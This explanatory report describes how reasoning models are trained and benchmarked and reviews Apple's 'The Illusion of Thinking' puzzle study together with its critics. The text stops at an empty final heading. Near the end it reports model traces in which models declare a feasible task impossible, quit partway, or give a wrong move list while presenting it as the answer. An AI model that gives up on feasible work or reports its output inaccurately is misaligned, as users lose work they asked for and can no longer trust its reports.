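# Evidence on the limits of reasoning models, from Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" to 2026

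## What is a reasoning model, and how is it tested?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out lengthy intermediate steps before giving an answer. OpenAI announced an early and influential one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and by 2026 the approach was standard among leading developers. Researchers compare these models mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are tests with fixed questions and scoring.

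Scores have risen fast, but since 2022 many studies have found that models with high scores fail on tasks that look easier. The best known, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that reasoning models fell to zero accuracy on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles were large enough. Such failures are puzzling given what the strongest models could do by December 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that several proof-checking programs verified every step. The same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,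 2026).

### From predicting text to writing out working

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one. Given a question, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of benchmarks, points out that models use the same loop for math and coding. Because of the randomness, a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

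The loop also explains why written working helps. Each run of the network does a limited amount of computation. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. According to theoretical work cited in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single run, but in theory each further token it writes extends what it can compute. An intermediate result, once written, becomes input for the next step. In 2022 researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to raise scores. The working that a model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought.

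Developers of reasoning models trained them to write out their reasoning before answering, rather than relying on a prompt to make them do it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI gave few details of how it trained o1 and hid the raw reasoning traces from users. DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

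DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model and a collection of questions with checkable answers. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A program then checked the results: for a math problem it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem it ran the code on test cases. A correct result earned a reward, and so did putting the working between designated markers. No one graded the working itself. The training algorithm then compared each response with the other 15 by computing its "advantage":

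advantage = (reward of this response − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 use the markers properly. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question provides no signal about correctness, so the model learns from questions it already solves some of the time.

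Over 10,400 training steps, this procedure raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew longer, although no reward asked for length, and partway through training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common as the model went back over earlier steps. This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote traces that mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added training on example conversations and human preferences for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a similar difference between its ordinary model GPT-4o, which averaged 12% on the same competition, and o1, which averaged 74%. o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question.

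Researchers still dispute whether such training creates new abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. It is clearer that the training relies on automatic checking. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot easily check whether a new research direction was a good choice. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR found models weaker at tasks that require judgment.

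Some developers let users switch off the long working. Experimenters can then compare the reasoning model with a non-reasoning model built on the same network, so any difference in score must come from the working or from the training that goes with it.

### What a benchmark score depends on

One early benchmark shows the usual design. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a model that writes computer code, on 164 short programming problems. Each problem had several automatic tests and counted as solved if the model's code passed all of them. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on the website GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems, and a model that has seen a solution may reproduce it.

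Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers sometimes add them deliberately to raise a score, but more often they get in by accident, because training data comes largely from the web, where people post benchmark files, worked solutions and teaching material. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that paraphrases and translations also count, and that a search for exact copies misses them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that a search for exact copies in one large training collection found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and about 32% of the entries in two widely used sets of science questions.

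These percentages measure exposure to test questions but not how much any model's score depends on it, since a model may have seen a question once among trillions of tokens and retained nothing from it. They do show that a high score on an old public test is weak evidence of how a model will do on new questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that test makers keep some questions private. Another remedy is to generate new problems by rule, which is part of the appeal of puzzles.

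Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. One condition that often comes up in disputes about failure is the token budget, the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response. A model that reaches this limit before giving an answer scores zero, just as it would if it had reasoned badly. When DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model's accuracy and the length of its responses both jumped.

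The other is tool use, letting a model call outside programs while it works, mainly to write and run code. Models have been unreliable at counting in text, for example, but a model that can run code may write a two-line program that counts without error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the software that wraps around a model, builds its prompts and passes its requests to tools. A published score depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model can do much better or worse with a different harness.

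### One attempt or many

Since a model's answers vary from attempt to attempt, a single percentage can hide a good deal. Researchers use three measures:

- pass@1 is the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt.
- pass@k is the share answered correctly at least once in k attempts.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share answered correctly on every one of k attempts.

The same model can look nearly perfect or quite unreliable depending on the measure. A model that has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each attempt, has a pass@1 of 90%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%. Its pass^4, the chance that all four are correct, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

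The example assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. Real failures tend to cluster, and clustering changes the result. Compare a second model that always solves nine questions in ten and never solves the tenth:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

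Users can learn which questions to avoid asking the second model. They can't do this with the first, but they can ask it the same question again and compare the answers.

Actual models fall in between. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents, which must look up orders and process returns by calling tools while a second language model plays the customer. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. So GPT-4o must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. GPT-4o is now old, but newer models still show the gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of one group of 48 tasks at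 least once in three attempts, but only 15 of them all three times.

In practice testers run n attempts per question, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and average these estimates over all questions:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formulas treat the attempts as interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this is valid only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world. For example, an agent that cancels a customer's order changes the task for its next attempt.

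The right measure depends on whether wrong answers can be filtered out. Codex solved 28.8% of its programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100, but Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to having an oracle that knows the tests pick the best attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker has something close to that oracle, because the checker rejects bad proofs. An airline passenger whose booking an agent has just changed has no such filter, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is the better measure in that case.

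### Observation, cause and forecast

Reports of failure often mix three kinds of claim that need different evidence. The first is an observation that a model failed a task under particular conditions. The second is an explanation of why it failed, such as that it cannot reason or that it ran out of tokens. The third is a prediction that every model of this kind will fail.

To assess a reported result, a reader needs to know the exact model version, the prompt, the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts. The reader also needs evidence that the task has a solution and that the scoring accepts it. The number of attempts matters less when the effect is large. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size. If a model fails all 25 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, but even that would be a collapse.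 Twenty-five attempts would be too few to establish a drop from 80% to 70%.

Testing a claim about cause requires an experiment that changes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. Millière and Rathkopf separate performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it can compute under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers readily accept that a system may score well without being competent, but much less often consider that a competent system may score badly. In one of their examples, language models did as well as the average person on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", then got worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One team concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Another replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models did badly without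 a tool for running code. Letting a model run code can test these explanations, because its score should recover only if counting was the obstacle.

This defense is easy to abuse, since someone can always name another obstacle after a model fails. An obstacle explains a failure only if removing it restores performance. Even then, the model still fails for anyone who has to use it with the obstacle in place.

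The forecast is the hardest to support. A mathematical proof can support it, but only for systems that meet the proof's assumptions. For example, the theorem that transformers cannot solve many step-by-step problems in one pass is correct, but reasoning models get around it by writing thousands of tokens. The other way is to give the same task to successive generations of models and record whether the point of failure moves. A study of one year's models cannot do that. Shojaee and colleagues observed a collapse in models available in the first half of 2025 and took this to suggest "a fundamental inference time scaling limitation" of reasoning models in general.

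## What did Apple's 2025 paper test and find?

Shojaee and five colleagues at Apple posted *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025 and revised it that November, shortly before presenting it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They wanted to see how a model's accuracy changes when a problem gets bigger but its rules stay the same. They also wanted to examine the model's reasoning traces, which tests of final answers don't cover.

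### Why the authors chose puzzles over math tests

"The Illusion of Thinking" first compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three math benchmarks: MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. Both kinds of model got the same total number of tokens. Non-reasoning models write much shorter responses, so they could make many attempts with the tokens a reasoning model used for one long trace. A question counted as solved if any attempt was correct (pass@k). The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025.

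This pattern has two possible explanations. Long reasoning may help more on harder questions. Or the older questions may have been in the training data, so that non-reasoning models could answer them from memory but would struggle on a newer test. "The Illusion of Thinking" notes that human contestants averaged higher scores in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 questions were no harder, yet the models did worse on them. The paper treats this as a possible sign of contamination. This is weak evidence, because the human average also depends on who enters, and each year's AIME has just 30 questions. The benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right, because researchers can't make an AIME question harder while keeping everything else about it fixed.

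An experimenter can make the Tower of Hanoi puzzle harder by adding a disk. The prompt can state all the rules, so the model needs no outside knowledge, and a program can check every move as well as the final position. Puzzles reduce contamination from training data but don't remove it. "The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledges that standard solution methods for its puzzles are probably in the training data. A model is less likely to have seen the full list of 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

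### The four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked by size on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to get the whole stack onto the right peg. On each move, the solver lifts the top disk from one peg and places it on another, but no disk may rest on a smaller one. Three disks take seven moves. In the table, disk 1 is the smallest and each stack is listed from bottom to top.

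| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 2 1 | – | – |
| 1. Disk 1 to the right | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 to the middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1 to the middle | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| 4. Disk 3 to the right | – | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 to the right | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 to the right | – | – | 3 2 1 |

The same method works for any number of disks, N. The largest disk can't move to the right peg until all the smaller ones are on the middle peg. So the solver moves the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, moves the largest to the right peg, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 31 for 5 disks to 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

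Checker Jumping uses a row of squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colors. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can reach the empty square by sliding from the square next to it or by jumping over one checker of the other color.

Every solution takes exactly (N + 1)² − 1 moves. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Every red checker must jump or be jumped by every blue one, so there are N² jumps of two squares each. One-square slides cover the remaining 2N squares, so the total is N² + 2N moves, or 24 with four checkers of each color.

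In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for larger puzzles, and it can't travel empty. Two pairs need 5 crossings and three pairs need 11.

Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty space for a third. The solver may move only the top block of a stack and must combine all the blocks into one stack that alternates between blocks from the two original stacks. For example, the stacks A-B and C-D must become D-B-C-A, with each stack listed from bottom to top. Solution lengths in River Crossing and Blocks World grow roughly linearly with N.

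Solution length, which "The Illusion of Thinking" calls compositional depth, is a poor guide to how hard one puzzle is compared with another. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every next move, so a long solution requires the solver to write out many moves carefully but not to search. A River Crossing solution is short, but the solver usually has several legal moves and must work out which of them lead to a solution. The paper therefore uses N mainly to compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

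### How the experiment worked

Most of the comparisons used two pairs of models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base model. The researchers chose these models because they could read the reasoning traces. When they needed to measure only accuracy, they added versions of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses.

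Each model made 25 attempts at every size of every puzzle. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, stayed at 1, so the attempts differed. The models could not run code, because the authors wanted to test whether they could carry out the steps themselves.

Each prompt gave the rules, included a small worked example, and required a complete list of moves in a fixed format. In the Tower of Hanoi, [3, 0, 2] meant "move disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2", with the pegs numbered from 0. The worked example for this puzzle was the seven-move solution shown above, so a model could solve three disks by copying it. The prompt also required the model to write out a full list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution in its working, which later let a program find those attempts in the trace.

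A simulator for each puzzle then played through the model's list of moves. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked at every move that the pegs existed, the starting peg held a disk, the named disk was on top, and the disk didn't land on a smaller one. At the end, it compared the final position with the goal. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made the whole list wrong. A model that wrote 254 correct moves and got only the last one wrong scored zero, the same as a model that failed on its first move.

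"The Illusion of Thinking" also excluded responses that did not follow the requested format. Its scores therefore measure how often a model solved the puzzle when it answered in the right format, which may differ from its overall success rate. The sample sizes may also have varied. For example, the paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 25.

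### Accuracy and effort as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, non-reasoning models did at least as well as reasoning models and used far fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The authors also gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, as they had on the math tests, and found the same three ranges. Extra attempts did not let the non-reasoning models catch up on medium-sized puzzles.

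The paper's abstract says the non-reasoning models did better on the small puzzles, while InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) says the two kinds performed similarly well. The difference in accuracy was modest, and it matters less in practice than the finding that long reasoning on an easy problem uses extra tokens and may gain nothing. Reasoning models also solved medium-sized puzzles that their non-reasoning counterparts could not, so the paper is not evidence that reasoning training is useless.

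Beyond some size, every reasoning model's accuracy collapsed. The exact point depended on the model, but the paper gives these approximate figures:

| Puzzle | Length of shortest solution | Where accuracy neared zero | Moves needed at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each color | 24 |
| River Crossing | roughly linear in N | 3 pairs | 11 |
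| Blocks World | roughly linear in N | 30 blocks | at least 30 |

Accuracy could fall steeply as disks were added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, reads the paper's graph as showing just under 80% accuracy at seven disks and almost none at eight. DeepSeek-R1 reached 18.2% accuracy at eight disks and collapsed at nine. However, each added disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, which goes from 127 moves at seven disks to 255 at eight.

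The collapse came at very different solution lengths in different puzzles, so length alone can't explain it. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, yet consistently failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that needed a small fraction of that.

Shojaee and colleagues found the change in effort, measured by the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, more surprising. At first the traces got longer as the puzzles grew, roughly in proportion to N. Near the point of collapse they started to get shorter, although the puzzles were still getting harder and most responses were well under the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. "The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that reasoning models have "an inherent compute scaling limit".

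The token counts show that the models stopped early, but not why. A model would write a shorter trace if it could make no further progress, but also if it started on a very long list and stopped because of the list's length. Someone would have to read the traces to tell these cases apart.

### What the traces contained

"The Illusion of Thinking" analyzed the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly with a program that searched each trace for lists of moves. The simulator checked each list, and the authors recorded how far into the trace it appeared, whether it was correct and, if not, which move was wrong.

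On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and reached correct ones later. On large puzzles, its reasoning traces contained no correct solutions, and it often settled on an early wrong attempt. In the Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, later attempts were less accurate than earlier ones. With five to seven disks, later attempts were slightly more accurate, and with eight or more, accuracy was close to zero throughout.

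The method may exaggerate the overthinking. When the same list of moves appeared several times in a trace, "The Illusion of Thinking" counted only its first appearance. The Tower of Hanoi has only one shortest solution, so after Claude found it, any later attempt that counted had to be a different list, and most of those are wrong. Accuracy would therefore tend to fall later in a trace even if Claude spent most of the remaining tokens confirming its correct answer.

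A published trace for two disks shows that kind of behavior. Claude wrote the correct three-move solution at once and then repeated it six times. The repetition wasted tokens, but Claude was not exploring wrong solutions. The prompt may have been partly responsible, because Claude twice wrote that the line describing the goal looked garbled or ambiguous, and then worked out again what it must mean.

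A second published trace, for River Crossing with two pairs, shows Claude making more serious errors about which moves were legal. Claude tried taking one actor and that actor's agent across and bringing the agent back, which is legal. It rejected the resulting position because the second actor was now with the first agent, overlooking that the second actor's own agent was also there. Later it accepted the same opening, then sent the second pair across. This broke the rule by leaving the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was on the other bank, but Claude missed the violation and declared the solution correct.

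The prompt for this puzzle contained a valid five-move solution for two pairs as its worked example, so Claude could have copied it. This failure can't be due to the length of the task. Claude applied the rule inconsistently from one position to the next. However, the authors chose this single trace as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors were.

### Giving the model the algorithm

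If a model fails because it can't find a method, supplying the method should help. "The Illusion of Thinking" tested this with the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping by adding pseudocode, an informal description of a program, to the prompt. The Tower of Hanoi prompt included the procedure described above (move N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the N − 1 disks onto it), so the model only had to carry it out.

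Accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at about the same puzzle size as before. "The Illusion of Thinking" calls this notable because devising a solution should take much more computation than following one. In a message that Marcus quotes, Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, pointed to this experiment and added that, judging by the traces, the models' "process is not logical and intelligent".

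A simpler explanation for the Tower of Hanoi result is that the pseudocode contained nothing new to Claude. In the two-disk trace, Claude called the puzzle a classic and wrote out the same recursive procedure. The experiment still helps explain why Claude failed on larger puzzles. Claude knew the method, so it must have either made mistakes in carrying it out or not tried to carry it out in full.

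"The Illusion of Thinking" included Checker Jumping partly because models were less likely to know its solution already. The pseudocode for this puzzle describes a search that tries every possible slide and jump and backs up at dead ends. Working through such a search without running code can take many more steps than the solution itself, and the model still has to find the right moves. The lack of improvement on Checker Jumping is therefore weaker evidence that models can't follow instructions. A stronger test would have supplied a rule that gives the correct next move from any position.

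### Where the first errors came

All-or-nothing scoring hides how far a model got, so "The Illusion of Thinking" also recorded the first illegal move in each failed solution. In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude's first error typically came around move 100 of 1,023. With eight disks, it came around move 40 or 50 of 255. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4 of 11. These figures may overstate how far a solution progressed, because the simulator flagged only illegal moves, and a legal move can still lead away from the goal.

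Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. The recursive procedure uses the same kinds of moves at both sizes, so according to the paper, a solver following it should do about equally well on each. "The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently across sizes.

Across all sizes of a puzzle, reasoning models made their first error later on average than non-reasoning models, but the position of that error varied more. On puzzles too large for either kind to solve, such as the Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, the non-reasoning model sometimes got further before its first error.

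A model that can write 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi fails on the fourth move of River Crossing, which is the hardest of these results to explain. Shojaee and colleagues argue that River Crossing is not mathematically harder at these sizes, since an 11-move River Crossing solution leaves far fewer possibilities to search through than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. They suggest that the models saw fewer large River Crossing puzzles in training and rely on learned solution patterns.

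The comparison of search spaces is not very informative, because a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure doesn't need to search. The explanation based on training data is a guess, since Apple's researchers could not inspect that data. River Crossing with three pairs is a renamed version of an old puzzle about three jealous husbands and their wives, and solutions to it are easy to find under its traditional names. If the models relied on memory, they may have failed to connect the actors and agents with the familiar version. The researchers could have tested this by giving the models the same puzzle under both names.

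### What the authors concluded

"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes from these results that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The June version, as InfoQ quotes it, also said that the findings reveal "fundamental limitations in current models". The November version changed this phrase to "several strengths and limitations".

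The experiments measured how often a handful of models from early 2025, working without tools, wrote out a complete list of moves with no illegal step. The collapse in that success rate was real and large. Concluding that the models fail at generalizable reasoning requires a further assumption, that a model which can reason about a puzzle will also carry out the solution reliably at any length. "The Illusion of Thinking" supports this assumption with the models' inconsistent errors and their failure to benefit from being given the algorithm. Its use of the word "fundamental" also implies a prediction about later models, which these experiments did not test.

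The paper lists three limitations. Puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning tasks and may not represent real-world problems or ones that depend on knowledge. Most of the experiments used closed models accessible only through APIs, so the researchers could not examine their internals. The simulators can check each step because every puzzle move is either legal or illegal, but many other fields have no such check.

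Apple and its researchers have since described the findings in quite different tones. In a summary of its conference papers, Apple (2025) presents the work as a study of strengths and limitations that may help make reasoning models more capable. Two of the paper's researchers, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, said in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a talk at the same conference, that current systems largely lack the abilities that make up true reasoning. They defined these as solving new problems, breaking them into steps, generalizing to new contexts, recombining partial results and generating new hypotheses. Besides the paper's findings, they drew on studies in which models failed after small changes to school math problems. The paper's four puzzles are relevant to some of these abilities, but they don't test whether a model can generate a new hypothesis.

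Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" to language models and took it as support for his long-standing argument that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data. He conceded a weakness in the paper, that many people also make mistakes on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. But he argued that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, so an advanced AI system should not share this failing. That is a reasonable demand, but it concerns reliability, and losing track somewhere in 255 moves does not show that a person is unable to reason. Soon after the paper appeared, reasoning models achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires original proofs (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

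## Were the Apple failures real or produced by the test?

Most of the failures were real. Critics found two flaws in the June 2025 version of "The Illusion of Thinking". The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles had solutions too long for the models' token limit, and the largest River Crossing puzzles, as the paper's main text described them, had no solution. Both flaws affected only puzzles well beyond the sizes at which accuracy collapsed, and the November version dropped those puzzles. Critics also found that models sometimes stopped before working through a long puzzle in full. This explains some of the Tower of Hanoi results, but not the failures on puzzles that take 11 or 24 moves.

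Many of these objections spread through a reply that its author meant as a joke. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued within days that Apple's results mainly reflected the design of its tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and Lawsen would have listed it as first author if the preprint site's rules had allowed that. After the reply went viral, Lawsen described it as a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen's admission that the "obvious satire" turned out to resemble papers people submit in earnest. Hongsup Shin of the Austin ML Journal Club apologized as late as November for having presented it as genuine research. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke". The reply did contain errors, but it also described both flaws that Apple's researchers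 later removed.

### Output limits

Lawsen used OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to estimate that each move in Apple's format takes about 10 tokens. The table uses this estimate to compare the length of Tower of Hanoi solutions with the 64,000-token limit for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
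|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

These models could not have written out the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi within their token budget, so failures at that size are no evidence about reasoning. The June version of Apple's paper tested up to 20 disks, according to *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, a software engineer's critique (Goedecke, 2025). But Claude's accuracy collapsed at eight disks, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of that budget.

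The reasoning trace also uses part of the budget. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) read from Apple's graphs that traces for moderately hard puzzles run to 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Adding 20,000 tokens to the eight-disk move list gives 22,550, about a third of the budget. Khan and colleagues assume 8 tokens per move, which still makes 13 disks the first impossible size. Accuracy had already neared zero at eight or nine disks, so they are wrong to write that this limit matches the failure points Apple reported.

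The first version of Lawsen's comment calculated a much lower ceiling because it assumed that a model had to rewrite its whole list after every move, so a solution of M moves would require writing 1 + 2 + … + M = M(M + 1)/2 moves. By that count, a seven-disk solution takes 81,280 tokens, which is over the limit, yet Claude solved most seven-disk puzzles. Readers pointed out that models wrote the list only once for large puzzles. Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits".

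Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the token limit in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. All the models still collapsed, even though no response reached the limit, so the limit can't have caused these failures. The researchers ran each puzzle only once per model, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

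Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, accepted that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limit and that the paper should have addressed this. Shojaee and colleagues did so in November, when they removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks and added an appendix of replies to critics. The appendix points out that the first mistake usually came long before the end of the list, whereas a model that was only running out of room would make no mistakes until it was cut off.

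### Did the models give up?

Apple's token counts showed that reasoning traces got shorter near the point of collapse, but not why. Several critics read what the models had written. Lawsen quotes a response, collected by a Twitter user, in which a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Lawrence Chan of the evaluator METR reran the Tower of Hanoi test in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the puzzle would take too many tokens to complete by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working through the steps. Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle. Early in its trace, the model wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and it spent the rest looking for a shortcut. With fewer disks, it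 wrote that the task would be tedious and then did it.

These traces are a good explanation for the drop in tokens on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. They also show that scores at different sizes measure different things. Goedecke says a small puzzle tests whether the model can work through the sequence of moves, while a large one tests whether it can invent a way to avoid that work. These runs don't show how far DeepSeek-R1 would have got with ten disks if it had tried to work through the moves.

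Chan is generous in calling the behavior "evidence of good judgment". The ten-disk list takes about 10,000 tokens, so DeepSeek-R1 was wrong to call it impossible. Claude sensibly explained the algorithm, but then gave a wrong list instead of leaving the list out. Lawsen accepts in the corrected comment that models may misjudge how much they can write. Chan suggests that the behavior comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards solving math problems and writing code, but rarely carrying out hundreds of steps by hand.

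Giving up can't explain the whole collapse. Claude started giving up at nine disks in Chan's runs, but it had already collapsed at eight in Apple's. An 11-move River Crossing solution and a 24-move Checker Jumping solution are also short enough to write out in full. Goedecke later added a note to the post calling this the best counterargument readers had raised.

If the length of the answer was the obstacle, asking for a few moves at a time should restore performance. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They split each Tower of Hanoi puzzle into stages, gave the model the current position at each stage, and asked for a fixed number of moves toward the goal. The model made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. It succeeded less often as the number of disks grew, and it failed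 consistently from about eight disks.

The number of tokens per request also dropped at the largest sizes, although each request still required only a short list. So models may write shorter traces on large puzzles even when the required answer is short. But the size of the whole puzzle was still visible to the model, which may have affected its responses.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that long answers were the only problem, but it has weaknesses. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared their results with Apple's curves for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, which they estimated by eye, rather than with Gemini's own performance on the undivided puzzle, so they can't say how much the stages helped or hurt Gemini. Dividing the puzzle also adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out from an unfamiliar position which part of the solution it has reached.

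Two other attempts to make the task easier made the results worse. In one, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns proposing moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks. It rarely made an illegal move but often cycled endlessly between the same positions. It kept using many tokens, so it had not stopped searching for a solution.

Su and colleagues had models make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the models didn't have to track the disks. They collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, again often because they repeated themselves. Su and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models this way, so the result shows little about the reasoning models in Apple's study.

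### The impossible river crossings

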